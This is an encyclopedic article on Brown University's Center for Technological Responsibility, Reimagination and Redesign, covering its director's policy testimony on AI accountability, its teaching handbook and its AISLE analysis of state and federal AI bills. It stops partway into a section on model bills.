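# Brown University's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign (CNTR)

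## What the centre is and how it works

The Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign (CNTR) is a research centre in the Data Science Institute at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a professor of computer science and data science, directs the centre. Its members study how automated systems affect people, analyse American bills about these systems, and produce teaching material for computer science courses.

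### Mission and founding

CNTR says its mission is to redefine computer science education, research and technology around the "needs, problems, and aspirations" of people, communities and society. The three nouns in its name refer to parts of this mission. Responsibility means changing teaching so that students learn to anticipate how a system will affect people once it is deployed. Reimagination refers to research, which the centre wants to base on society's needs. Redesign means working with the people most affected by software and technology policy. In a small example of redesign, CNTR (2026) reported in its review of the 2025–26 academic year that it had advised the Digital Equity Project, a Rhode Island community initiative that measures data transfer rates to find places with poor internet access.

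The mission gives a general direction without setting a target, so it is not enough on its own to judge whether the centre has succeeded. At its first anniversary, CNTR promised to serve the needs of all, "and especially those that technology has left behind". The current mission statement omits that phrase, though CNTR's home page still singles out people whom technological development has historically underserved.

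Plans for the centre go back to 2022. The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown professor Suresh Venkatasubramanian tackles societal impact of computer science* (2022) reported that Venkatasubramanian intended it to combine research, new curricula and work with community groups. Leah Rosenbloom, a doctoral student helping to set the centre up, said that much technology existed to make money and to help state governments control people, and that the centre would be "a resistance to that". In February 2023 Brown's faculty voted to create the Data Science Institute from 1 July. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Faculty vote to establish Data Science Institute* (2023), an established centre for computational molecular biology and the proposed CNTR were to anchor the institute.

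Brown announced the centre's founding in 2023, according to an article that CNTR republished in December 2024. However, the centre dates its start to April 2024 and celebrated its first anniversary in April 2025.

### The director's career

Venkatasubramanian trained in algorithms and computational geometry, the study of efficient procedures for solving problems about shapes and distances. At the University of Utah, he won an early-career award from the National Science Foundation for work on the geometry of probability, according to CNTR's *Suresh Venkatasubramanian*. He later did more research on privacy and fairness. Brown University lists a journal award for his work on auditing "black-box" models, which means testing a system through its inputs and outputs without seeing its inner workings. He was also a founding member of FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness, accountability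 and transparency in computing, according to his biography at Data & Society, a research institute on whose board he sits.

Outside the university, he spent four years on the board of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in Utah. He also sat on a research council for New York City's Failure to Appear Tool, which concerns the risk that defendants will miss their court dates. In addition, he served on a Utah state commission on privacy and discrimination.

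In 2021 he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as assistant director for science and justice. There he co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document that the White House published in October 2022. He returned to Brown when the 15-month post ended on 15 August 2022. According to the Computing Community Consortium, or CCC (2023), he next wanted to move "beyond critique" by having students imagine technology for vulnerable communities from the start, rather than building first and dealing with the damage later, as engineers usually had.

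### Three basic terms, and the limits of a mathematical fix

A hiring filter illustrates the terms used in this field. Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications, half from men and half from women. Software scores them all, and recruiters read only the top 100.

The filter is an automated decision system (ADS), which is software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people, whether or not anyone calls it AI. Recruiters still choose whom to hire, but the software has already rejected 900 applicants. Suppose 70 of the remaining 100 are men because the software marks down gaps in employment, and more women than men have taken time out to raise children. If those gaps are a poor predictor of who can do the job, this is algorithmic discrimination, which means that an automated system causes or adds to unjustified worse treatment of, or worse results for, a legally protected group. This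 can happen even if the software is never given applicants' sex.

Accountability means that identifiable people can be questioned about a system, must justify what they did, and can face consequences. If a hiring filter rejects an applicant, and the employer blames the vendor while the vendor blames the employer's settings, the applicant has no one to hold accountable, even if the filter chooses well.

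An engineer's first instinct is to write fairness as an equation, for instance that the filter must pass men and women at the same rate, and adjust the scores until 50 of each get through. Venkatasubramanian's field produced many methods of this kind. In January 2019, before the centre existed, he and four co-authors criticised them in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019). Their criticism focused on abstraction, the habit of isolating one component and ignoring what surrounds it, which computer science depends on. They argued that abstraction can make a technical remedy for unfairness ineffective or inaccurate, and sometimes dangerous, because fairness belongs to the whole social setting and a model is only one part of that.

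Selbst and colleagues named five traps, which the hiring filter can illustrate. The Framing Trap is considering too little of the process. The filter may satisfy the equation by passing 50 men and 50 women, but the hires will still be unequal if recruiters then favour the men. The Portability Trap is reusing the repaired filter in a different setting. If an engineer moves it from a warehouse to a hospital, where different qualities matter, the old definition of fairness may no longer fit. The Formalism Trap is treating the equation as all there is to fairness. Equal pass rates leave out whether a rejected applicant can learn the reason and contest it, which many people would count as part of fair treatment. The Ripple Effect Trap is forgetting that a new tool changes the organisation around it. Applicants start writing for the software, and recruiters stop trusting their own reading. The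 Solutionism Trap is assuming that the answer must be technology, when the company might do better with no filter.

The paper's conceptual argument explains how a fix can fail, but does not measure how often fixes do fail. One objection is that an outsider can check a pass rate in an afternoon, whereas "attention to social context" is much harder to inspect, and a company could claim it while changing nothing. The paper is best read as arguing that the equation is not enough on its own. Read that way, it also explains much about the centre, starting with whom it recruits.

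### Faculty and students

CNTR's affiliated faculty grew from six to seventeen during 2025–26, though the starting figure is a little uncertain because the centre had counted nine at its anniversary in April 2025. Affiliates come from Brown and elsewhere and give time to particular projects rather than being employed by the centre. The permanent core is small, with four people listed under leadership: the director, a programme manager, a communications and events coordinator, and an executive assistant. The nine "core collaborators" include computer scientists, a historian, an anthropologist, a philosopher and a scholar of Africana studies. The centre counted five doctoral students in April 2025, and its roster now lists ten in computer science. It also lists five industry affiliates, one of whom works at Adobe.

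Students do much of the centre's work. For AISLE, its project for describing AI bills, CNTR (2026) credited 17 undergraduates and five graduate students with reading the bills and filling in the questionnaires. Their help gives a small centre enough people to read a large number of bills. Venkatasubramanian told Brown University (2026) that he had also come to realise how "invaluable" the project was as an education for students in technical and non-technical subjects.

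The centre trains people from other universities too. Its AI Policy Summer School takes 14 graduate students in computing and related fields for two weeks. They study the fundamentals of AI policy and then go to Washington to discuss priorities with congressional offices. The first round, in 2025, drew 267 applications. The centre planned a second for July 2026.

Jenn Wang, then a Brown undergraduate, and Kayla Huang devised another scheme, the Paragon Policy Fellowship, which sends teams of six to eight students to work with a state or local government for a semester. By October 2024 it had placed 142 students from more than 90 universities, according to *Brown CS Student Jenn Wang Receives A PIT-UN Grant* (Stuart-Cunningham, 2024). One team worked for Lebanon, New Hampshire, a city whose technology review committee has perhaps three members, and outlined the parts of a framework for buying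 AI systems. Venkatasubramanian and two other academics guided the writing of a handbook for institutions that want to copy the scheme.

### The Socially Responsible Computing Handbook

The centre's main contribution to teaching is the *Brown Socially Responsible Computing Handbook*, a joint project with the computer science department's Socially Responsible Computing programme. The handbook is an open resource with modules on privacy, accessibility, automated decision making and generative AI. Instructors can add its case studies, discussion prompts and classroom activities to existing technical courses. The alternative, a separate ethics course, would let students treat the subject as somebody else's concern.

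A companion curriculum sets out what students should learn and in which courses. Brown CS's *Purpose of the Curriculum* specifies how deeply they should learn each idea, from being aware of it to understanding it, identifying it unprompted, analysing it, or implementing it in a technical decision. Introductory courses teach that any dataset simplifies what it describes, and that a developer's perspective shapes the choice of variables. In the first AI course, students learn to distinguish between bias from society, from the dataset and from the system's parameters. Intermediate courses ask them to recognise "techno-solutionist" attitudes, which correspond to the last trap in the 2019 paper. More advanced students analyse when an automated decision is appropriate and when a human should decide.

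CNTR's *Socially Responsible Computing (SRC) Curriculum Handbook* was the idea of Michelle Ding, then an undergraduate and now a doctoral student at the centre. Student teams gather material from several disciplines and condense it into short primers and reading lists. By April 2025, more than 20 students were working on it in three research teams. According to the Handbook, the 2026–27 teams cover AI, privacy and sustainability, while other students develop the Handbook as a product. The centre recruits a new cohort each semester. Faculty advisers include Julia Netter, who teaches philosophy and computer science and coordinates the department's programme, and the ecologist Stephen Porder, who advises on sustainability.

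Some evidence on this style of teaching comes from a related Brown project. Researchers asked students in a second-year computer systems course to build a privacy feature for stakeholders with conflicting demands. Students' design choices and the values they prioritised depended on which conflict they were given, so the framing of an assignment can change the code students write. A single assignment cannot show whether the lesson lasts into their first job.

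### Funders and data partners

CNTR names the Data Science Institute, the MacArthur Foundation, the Ford Foundation and several anonymous donors as its funders. Both foundations' grant records list the amounts they gave. For the AISLE project, CNTR's *Understanding AI Legislation* (2025) acknowledges money from the Media and Democracy Fund and data from Plural Policy, which sells software for tracking legislation.

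| Supporter | Date | What it gave | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur Foundation | 2022 | $40,000 | A workshop on putting the Blueprint into practice |
| MacArthur Foundation | 2023 | $300,000 over four years | Flexible support for the centre |
| Ford Foundation | August 2023 | $275,000, to July 2026 | Core support for the centre |
| Public Interest Technology University Network (PIT-UN) | October 2024 | $90,000 | 150 Paragon fellows and the handbook for copying the scheme |
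| MacArthur Foundation | 2025 | $450,000 over three years | Flexible support for the centre |
| Ford Foundation | May 2025 | $275,000, to July 2027 | Core support for the centre |
| Media and Democracy Fund | By March 2025 | Money, amount not stated | AISLE |
| Plural Policy | By March 2025 | Access to legislative data | AISLE |

The four general grants come to $1.3 million. Such grants matter to a young centre because they can pay for staff and for projects that no funder has asked for. Brown CS (2023) also announced a PIT-UN grant for changes to computing education from high school through college, and both PIT-UN and Google Research have funded the Handbook. According to Plural, the centre used its system in an early survey to find, track and sort 610 state bills on AI. The centre asks others to be open to questions, so it is awkward that outsiders cannot work out how much of its budget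 comes from anonymous gifts, for which neither names nor amounts are available.

Brown received two further grants in 2021, before the centre existed. MacArthur gave $202,874 and, according to its records, the Ford Foundation gave $188,720, each for an assignment from Brown to the White House science office. Neither grant record includes the name of the person assigned, but the dates overlap with Venkatasubramanian's time at that office.

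### ARIA, a separate institute

Venkatasubramanian also helped found the AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants (ARIA), a much larger venture at Brown. Brown University (2025) announced it on 29 July 2025 with a five-year, $20 million grant from the National Science Foundation. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick leads ARIA, and Venkatasubramanian is co-director. Both are principal investigators on the award, which runs from October 2025 to September 2030, according to the award record reproduced by Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health.

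ARIA works on trustworthy AI assistants for mental and behavioural health care. Its researchers want to build systems that reason better about cause and effect and about the person using them, and to find ways to measure whether an assistant's behaviour fits human needs and values. At the launch meeting in November 2025, they discussed a trust rating for mental health systems modelled on *Consumer Reports*, the American product-testing magazine (Brown University, 2025).

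CNTR and ARIA have different leaders and budgets, but they are connected. Pavlick contributes to CNTR and has said that ARIA will ask which systems for mental health support should not exist at all.

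## What its director argues about AI accountability

Suresh Venkatasubramanian argues that organisations should have to show that an automated system works and is fair before they use it on people. He has told the Senate, state legislators and other researchers that the law should require this. His argument builds on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which he helped write at the White House.

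### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, after a year of public consultation. Its principles apply to any system that is automated and could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services. The *Blueprint* uses this two-part test rather than a definition of AI because technical definitions change quickly and simpler software can also do harm. The test covers software used in policing, education, housing, credit, hiring, health care and government benefits, whether a public agency or a private company runs it.

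The hiring filter from the previous section easily meets the test. The table lists the five principles and how each might apply to the filter.

| Principle | What a deployer should do | Example: the hiring filter |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Consult affected communities and experts, test before launch, monitor afterwards, and be ready to withdraw the system | Check that high scorers do the job well, and drop the filter if they do not |
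| Algorithmic discrimination protections | Use representative data, guard against proxies (data that stand in for a protected trait), and test for unequal results | Measure whether marking down career gaps shuts out women |
| Data privacy | Collect only the data the task strictly needs, and ask permission to use it | Leave applicants' social media accounts alone |
| Notice and explanation | Tell people in plain language that a system is in use, who is responsible for it and why it produced a result | Tell rejected applicants that software scored them, and why they scored low |
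| Human alternatives, consideration and fallback | Offer an opt-out where appropriate, and a person who can quickly correct mistakes | Let an applicant ask a recruiter to read the application |

The authors also wanted independent evaluators to check systems for safety and discrimination, and deployers to publish the results "whenever possible".

According to its opening disclaimer, the Blueprint is non-binding, is not government policy and creates no right enforceable in court. The disclaimer also allows exceptions, such as letting police withhold notice of a system to protect their sources and methods.

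Critics noticed the weakness at once. The HR Policy Association's *White House Issues Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), written for employers, described the approach as "treading (very) lightly" and as a step back from what the White House had first called for. Senior officials expected departments to enforce the ideas sector by sector. The housing department, for example, would investigate discrimination in housing prices. However, Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) pointed out that some companies wanted to advance the technology as fast as possible despite any problems, and that their behaviour made voluntary guardrails nearly impossible.

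Later federal actions partly support the critics. In February 2023, President Biden directed agencies in Executive Order 14091 to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination. He issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, issued memorandum M-24-10. It required agencies whose AI affected people's rights to test it, check it for discrimination, notify people it had harmed and let them seek human review. These duties closely resemble the Blueprint's principles, but they applied only to federal agencies.

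President Trump revoked both orders on 20 January 2025. That April, OMB replaced its memorandum with M-25-21, which kept the requirements for testing, monitoring, human oversight and appeals for "high-impact" uses but dropped the separate duty to assess and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

The Blueprint has also influenced state politics. Connecticut set up a working group on AI in 2023 and told it to draw on the Blueprint, according to *Lawmakers Review Sweeping AI Bill* by CBIA, the state's main business association. Maryland legislators considered a resolution on aligning with the document in 2024, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2024). Non-binding principles can therefore change what officials write into rules, but a new president can undo much of that in a day, a problem Venkatasubramanian would address through legislation.

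### The case to Congress

He made that case to the Senate's homeland security committee on 8 March 2023. Senator Ron Johnson announced a Republican boycott of the hearing because the chairman, Gary Peters, would not let the psychologist Jordan Peterson testify by video. No Republican questions the three witnesses in the transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2023).

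Venkatasubramanian began with how machine learning differs from ordinary programming. Programmers normally write the rules that a computer follows. In machine learning, they write a procedure that uses large amounts of past data to produce a second algorithm, which makes the decisions. He called such systems "algorithms for making algorithms". Because nobody wrote the second algorithm's rules, nobody knows for sure whether it works or why it gives a particular answer. His example was software that reads tissue scans for cancer. It might clear a sick patient or send a healthy one for harmful treatment, and doctors would not be able to tell that it had failed.

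In his written testimony, Venkatasubramanian (2023) described real cases of automated systems failing. A company's AI cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, and the drivers lost bonuses. Software for deploying police learned from earlier arrests, so it kept sending officers back to neighbourhoods they already patrolled, even when other places had more crime. A benefits system turned people down because of data entry errors and other flaws, which came to light only after someone demanded an explanation. The cases show that these failures happen and have different causes, but not how common they are.

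He asked Congress to write six ideas into law, for government and also for private companies whose systems affect people:

- independent testing for safety, effectiveness and discrimination, before deployment and continually afterwards;
- clear lines of responsibility for overseeing each system;
- an account of the likely harms in the particular setting, with a plan to reduce them;
- notice that an algorithm is in use, and the reasons for individual decisions;
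- a human alternative where reasonable, and human help when the system fails;
- mandatory reporting on all of the above.

A recent failure illustrates the fifth idea. People claiming government benefits had to prove their identity through a private company's system, which relied partly on facial recognition and failed especially often for people with darker skin. Many then waited hours on the phone to reach a person.

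When Peters asked who should enforce such rules, Venkatasubramanian suggested the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, for private companies, and OMB and the National AI Initiative Office for government. He did not propose specific penalties. That leaves a gap, since accountability requires consequences, and a company could file every report without changing its behavior.

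### Why voluntary practice falls short

At the Senate's AI Insight Forum on 24 October 2023, CNTR's director explained more fully why companies will not do this unprompted. Executives, engineers and compliance staff had told him that the problem was incentives. A company that spends time on careful testing may lose out to a rival that skips it, at least in the short term. Companies also did not know what rules the federal government would eventually write, so they preferred to wait. The speed of AI development also pushed them to spend billions of dollars before they understood the pitfalls.

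This is a collective action problem, in which each company might accept a rule that applied to all of them but has little reason to follow it alone. The argument is plausible, but it is based on private conversations rather than a survey.

He also argued that companies should "show their work" to an independent authority, as his students do for him, rather than evaluate themselves. Technology companies often object that this would expose trade secrets. He answered that makers of cars, planes, drugs and food already have to demonstrate that their products are safe, and still keep their secrets.

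The comparison is limited because a regulator can test a drug against a particular disease, while a customer may use one language model for hundreds of purposes. He partly addresses this in his advice on government purchasing, which is that each buyer should test a system for the specific task it will perform and forbid other uses.

### Testimony in the states

With no federal law of this kind, much of the activity has moved to the states. CNTR reports that in 2025–26 it testified on proposed AI laws in Rhode Island, Maryland, Colorado and Connecticut, and to a working group of legislators from several states.

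The Rhode Island General Assembly announced that CNTR's director would brief a Senate committee on 3 March 2025 about how state and federal law regulates AI. That winter, he also spoke by video in Maryland on SB 936, a bill placing duties on companies that develop or deploy "high-risk" AI. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2025) lists him as providing information, which means he took no formal position on the bill.

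Other groups did take sides on the bill. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, and the Electronic Transactions Association, which represents payment companies, opposed it. EPIC, a privacy organisation, supported it in *(Maryland) S.B. 936*, arguing that Maryland could protect residents' rights while encouraging innovation. The legislature adjourned in April 2025 without passing the bill.

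A bill may have to be narrowed a great deal before it passes, as happened in Connecticut. A 2024 version passed the state Senate 24 to 12 but stalled in the House. The 2025 version, SB 2, covered "consequential decisions" in employment, education, housing, insurance, health care and other areas, and also failed. The 2026 bill, SB 5, regulates automated decisions only in employment, but adds rules on matters such as companion chatbots. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026), the committee's version would require openness about AI that is a substantial factor in hiring, firing or discipline. Workers could also examine and correct third-party data used against them. An employer accused of discrimination could cite its own anti-bias testing in its defence.

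Three technology industry groups opposed SB 5. NetChoice considered parts of it unconstitutionally vague, the Chamber of Progress predicted higher compliance costs, and the Computer and Communications Industry Association called the framework unworkable. Several unions wanted a stronger bill that would let workers sue. Four Brown students wrote in support on behalf of the AI Robotics Ethics Society, not CNTR. Connecticut's House gave the bill final approval on 1 May 2026, according to the law firm Dechert's summary, *Bipartisan Support For AI Regulation In Connecticut* (2026).

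### Do such rules slow innovation?

Daniel O'Keefe, Connecticut's commissioner for economic development, opposed the 2025 bill on economic grounds. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025), he thought it risky to regulate AI early, considered new discrimination rules unnecessary, and feared that companies would leave the state rather than comply. He preferred to strengthen existing rules and wanted neighbouring states to act together. Thierer (2025) also opposed the bill in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to CT SB 2*, on behalf of a think tank that favours free markets and limited government.

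Venkatasubramanian had answered this general objection at the 2023 forum, where he called the conflict between equity and innovation "a false choice". He gave three examples of research that began as a response to harm and found wider uses. Methods for finding bias in an algorithm can also reveal bias in the human decisions it learned from. Techniques for explaining an AI system's predictions have helped scientists make discoveries in cosmology and chemistry. Privacy technology lets analysts learn from American census data without exposing individuals.

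He also described his hometown, where cars, carts, motorcycles and pedestrians shared roads with few marked lanes. The lack of lanes slowed traffic. He argued that clear rules for technology, like marked lanes, would let people move faster because they would know what to expect from one another.

The examples show that work on fairness can produce useful inventions, but not what a legal duty costs a small company, which concerned many of Connecticut's business witnesses. The road analogy also does not answer O'Keefe's strongest point, because a company can leave Connecticut much more easily than it can leave the United States. A federal law would address that, and Venkatasubramanian has asked for one. NetChoice made a related complaint in 2026 about the "unsustainable patchwork" of state laws, but it wanted Connecticut to drop the rules and keep only the workforce training.

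### Advice to governments

Venkatasubramanian co-wrote a rapid expert consultation for the National Academies, which advise American policymakers on science, about how state and local governments should use AI. According to CNTR's summary, he and his co-authors urged leaders to avoid extreme hype about both the promise and the dangers of AI, and to adopt it through careful experiment.

During his Senate testimony, Peters asked him to describe a federal agency using AI accountably. Before buying anything, he said, the agency would consult the people the system would affect and define the system's exact task. The vendor would have to supply evidence that the system worked for that task, and the results of efforts to reduce unequal outcomes. The agency would share people's data only for development, in a tightly controlled setting. After launch, staff who knew the subject would watch for wrong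 answers, and the agency would re-test the system regularly in case the data had changed. The vendor would also provide tools to explain the system's behaviour.

A small city such as Lebanon, New Hampshire, where Paragon fellows helped to outline a purchasing framework, could struggle to do all this.

He gave the Senate committee one example of hype to avoid, the "affective computing" software that some vendors claim can detect emotions from people's faces or the way they walk. He told the senators that no science supported such inferences and that most of the claims were "completely bogus".

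The centre has several other ways to reach policymakers. Its director and Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown, co-chair the AI and algorithms subcommittee of the US Technology Policy Committee at the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists. The subcommittee answers government requests for information and publishes short technical briefs. He also belongs to the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, coordinated by the research lab of Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office for much of 2022. With the group, he has co-written briefs on open-source AI, international governance and AI assurance (ways to check that a system does what its maker claims). The centre ran its AI Policy Summer School again in 2026, with Brown's Watson School as co-sponsor. According to CNTR, the students met members of Congress and officials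 from executive agencies.

### Surveillance, sovereignty and power

Much of this advice is about making the technology industry's products safer without changing the industry itself. Some of Venkatasubramanian's more recent writing is about the industry's power. CNTR lists an opinion piece he wrote for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, titled *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy*. Surveillance capitalism is a business model in which companies collect personal data to predict and influence what people do. The title goes further than his Senate testimony, in which he asked for limits on the use of personal data but did not attack the business model itself.

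Brown researchers made a related argument about countries in *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race*, published by TechPolicy.Press. Many governments want "sovereign AI", meaning that they can develop the technology without depending on others. The researchers argued that technology companies have turned this wish into a subscription service, in which governments pay for a feeling of control while the companies remain "the true powers behind the scenes". If the researchers are right, a country could spend heavily on sovereign AI and become more dependent on its suppliers.

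Such arguments are hard to turn into rules. Testing a hiring filter for bias doesn't change who owns the computers it runs on. Venkatasubramanian addressed this problem in June 2025 in a keynote at FAccT, the fairness conference he helped to found. In the abstract (CNTR, 2025), he wrote that "structural critique must coexist with the need for operational pathways". In other words, researchers should keep asking who holds power and whether a system should exist, while also giving institutions steps they can follow now. He asked the field how to build something "both honest and useful". His six requirements for Congress provide some of the practical steps but mostly don't address who owns the technology.

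### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Others think this agenda overlooks the largest dangers. At the 2023 hearing Jason Matheny, the president of the research organisation RAND, warned that AI could help people develop new cyber weapons and advanced biological weapons, and said the country was unprepared. He wanted the government to consider tracking the powerful computing hardware used for AI. Peters worried that the technology was moving too fast for the usual approach of waiting for harm and then regulating. Both wanted the committee to prepare for larger harms, though neither asked it to neglect present ones.

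Peters ended by asking each witness about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like abilities across many kinds of task. Venkatasubramanian replied, "AGI does not keep me up at night." He worried about people going to jail because of an error in a machine learning system, which he said would be the same problem if the system were an AGI. He said the committee's time was "well spent pondering the harms that we are facing right now". He argued that rules written for those harms would adjust as the technology improved, because "the new tech is like the old tech, just supercharged". In his written testimony, he also rejected the idea that AI systems were "about to bring about the downfall of humanity".

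His reasoning works well for decisions about individuals, because a wrongly imprisoned person needs a way to challenge the decision however advanced the software is. The same reasoning works less well for Matheny's examples. If someone uses AI to design a pathogen, the system has done what its user wanted, so it would pass a test for accuracy or bias, and a right of appeal would not help the victims.

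In a 2025 abstract, he wrote that large language models "destabilize assumptions faster than institutions can adapt", which also makes his confidence that the rules would keep up look weaker.

The two agendas overlap. Matheny also wanted standards backed by independent tests or audits, which is close to the first item on Venkatasubramanian's list. Connecticut's legislators addressed both concerns in one bill. The committee's version of SB 5 contains the rules on automated employment decisions and protects employees of the largest AI developers who report potentially catastrophic dangers.

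## How the centre analyses AI legislation

Besides testifying on individual bills, CNTR tries to describe hundreds of bills at once, and has used two methods. In AISLE, trained students read each bill and answer the same list of mostly yes-or-no questions. CNTR began AISLE in 2023, when state legislators were introducing bills on subjects from facial recognition to data privacy. Some of these bills were substantial, while others had little to do with AI beyond the title. In a separate study with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), researchers used software to sort bills by subject, look for copied text and map definitions.

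### From a bill to a profile

AISLE's data team collects bills and cleans up their text. According to Brown University, the bills come from LegiScan, a large legislative database. The policy team writes the questionnaire and decides which bills to evaluate. Scorers then read each bill and answer the questions, and the result for each category is the percentage of "yes" answers. A public bill profile shows the results, a summary of the bill, the answers that the centre considers most important, and a spider graph, a chart with one spoke for each category.

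CNTR (2025) published version 1 of the questions in March 2025. One question on accountability is "Does the bill require a transparency report?" One on bias is "Does the bill mandate ongoing monitoring and evaluation of AI systems for bias?" One on jobs is "Does the bill specify resources to train the labor force for AI-related skills?"

The bias category has seven questions. Suppose a bill about hiring software imposes no requirements, but defines algorithmic discrimination, lists the protected groups, names employment as the sector it covers, and suggests that companies check their data for bias. It would get four "yes" answers, or 57%, which is above the 50% line CNTR used for "high coverage".

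A second hypothetical bill might omit the definitions and cover AI systems in general, without naming any sector. It would restrict systems that produce discriminatory results, set out a method for reducing discrimination, and require companies to keep monitoring for it. This bill would get three "yes" answers, or 43%, and fall below the threshold, even though it would help a rejected applicant far more than the first bill.

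This happens because every question counts equally. The categories also differ greatly in length. "Institution", which is about creating public bodies to oversee AI, has four main questions, so a bill needs only two "yes" answers for high coverage. Data protection has 28, so a bill needs 14. One phrase can also count twice. A reference to data security answers the question of whether the bill mentions data security, and it can also count as a right to privacy under the scorers' glossary, which CNTR (2025) published with the questions.

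CNTR could give strong duties more weight, but it would have to decide which duties matter most, and the result would look more like a grade. The percentages are best used as an index to what a bill mentions, and judging how strong the bill is still requires reading it.

### The 2025 pilot

CNTR first tried version 1 on 23 bills. It found that 95% defined AI or ADS, and 83% had a definition very similar to an established one. Only 30% defined concepts related to generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Just one bill defined generative AI models by a measurable quantity of resources.

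Ten of the 23 bills reached the 50% line in accountability and transparency, in bias and discrimination, and in institution. Only one reached it in data protection, and the bills contained little on the labour force. No bill had high coverage in all six categories, which included a general one for definitions, scope and enforcement. Five bills had high coverage in the four categories other than data protection and labour. The data protection result may be a poor measure of legislators' interest in privacy, because many states deal with privacy in separate bills.

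In CNTR's pilot, 68.8% of state bills had high coverage in at least half the categories, compared with 14.2% of federal bills. CNTR's published list (2025) has 16 state bills and seven federal ones, so the percentages correspond to 11 state bills and one federal bill. The federal sample is so small that one more bill meeting this threshold would have doubled the federal percentage.

If state and federal bills were equally likely to reach the threshold, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about three times in 100. That would be fair evidence of a real difference if the sample were random, but CNTR acknowledged that its selection did not represent the full range of AI bills. Judging by their titles, two of the seven federal bills were mainly about the workforce. Three of the state bills had "automated decision tools" in their titles, and such bills are likely to do well on questions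 about accountability and bias.

In the pilot, CNTR also compared the bills with three model bills, which are templates that legislators may copy or adapt. It divided the number of "yes" answers that a bill and a template shared by the number that appeared in either. If they shared 15 out of 30, the overlap was 50%. Many bills were closer to one template than to the others. This measure can show that two texts deal with the same subjects, but their wording may be quite different.

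### The portal and the Legislation Lab

CNTR opened the AISLE portal to the public on 2 March 2026. The library then held over 5,000 bills, about 100 of which had profiles. By the time the first group finished work in May, students had scored 136 bills, according to CNTR (2026). That is less than 3% of the library at its launch size.

The questionnaire has also grown to cover education and synthetic content, such as deepfakes. CNTR says it has 158 questions in seven categories, while Brown University says it has 159 in six, omitting the institutions category.

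One early profile covers Hawaii's HB 1782, a bill on AI and the protection of minors. The profile shows that the bill has many data protection measures and some on accountability, and it highlights a private right of action, which would let individuals sue.

The scorers belong to the Legislation Lab. In the first round, 25 students trained and practised for a week, and then each read about two bills a week for 12 weeks. A bill counted as scored once at least one graduate student and two undergraduates had evaluated it. For the summer of 2026, the lab invited undergraduates from any university to work remotely for four to five hours a week, and they didn't need experience of AI policy. Fourteen of the first group returned, and the new group has taken on longer bills.

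Having three readers per bill is an improvement on the pilot, when the centre had few scorers and warned that their biases or inconsistencies could affect the results. However, CNTR's reports on the pilot and the first group don't include a measure of how often scorers agreed.

*AIReg-Bench* (2025) measured agreement on a related task, in which legal experts judged whether descriptions of AI systems complied with the European Union's AI Act. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers called this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Two experts with opposite leanings caused much of the disagreement, and without them the figure rose to 0.786. AISLE's scorers have an easier job, since finding a clause usually takes less judgement than deciding whether a company has obeyed it. But they have less legal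 training, and with only three of them, one unusual scorer can make a large difference.

### Sorting 1,804 bills by subject

Software can analyse far more bills than students can, though less carefully. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,804 bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025, of which 1,564 came from the states and Washington, D.C., and 240 from Congress. CNTR and the ACLU produced the report together, and the ACLU released it in January 2026.

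The researchers selected bills by keyword. They kept any bill that contained "artificial intelligence" even once, but generally required several mentions of other terms, such as "facial recognition". They left out about 89 budget bills. They also excluded bills from Puerto Rico, whose legislature has introduced over 20 on AI, because these are in Spanish and the software handled only English.

The researchers then used topic modelling, which finds words that tend to occur together. For example, "patient", "hospital" and "nursing" formed one topic, and "school", "student" and "teacher" formed another. The software estimated how likely each bill was to belong to each of 12 topics, and the researchers assigned it to every topic with a probability of at least 25%. They set aside 45 bills that matched no topic well enough, and grouped the 12 topics by hand into seven clusters.

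| Cluster | Bills | Share from the states |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic content and generative AI | 542 | 92% |
| AI task forces | 531 | 77% |
| AI and education | 335 | 83% |
| Consumer protection and system regulation | 319 | 90% |
| AI and health | 189 | 90% |
| AI and law enforcement | 144 | 92% |
| Social media safety | 106 | 91% |

The numbers add up to more than 1,804 because a bill could belong to several clusters. The total number of AI bills is a poor measure of how much regulation legislators are proposing, because about 30% of the bills were about setting up task forces, which study AI without necessarily restricting it. The consumer protection and system regulation cluster, which is the closest to Venkatasubramanian's own proposals, had 319 bills.

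Some bills had little to do with AI. The health cluster included a Virginia bill requiring hospital emergency departments to have a physician on duty. The education cluster included a Texas resolution congratulating a high school team on winning an agricultural issues contest. The clusters are useful for seeing broad patterns, but the exact counts for the smaller ones may be less reliable.

### Tracing copied text

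Pham and colleagues also searched the 1,804 bills for text resembling three model bills: one written by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group; one reportedly developed by Workday, a human resources software company; and one from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative network of state legislators and businesses.

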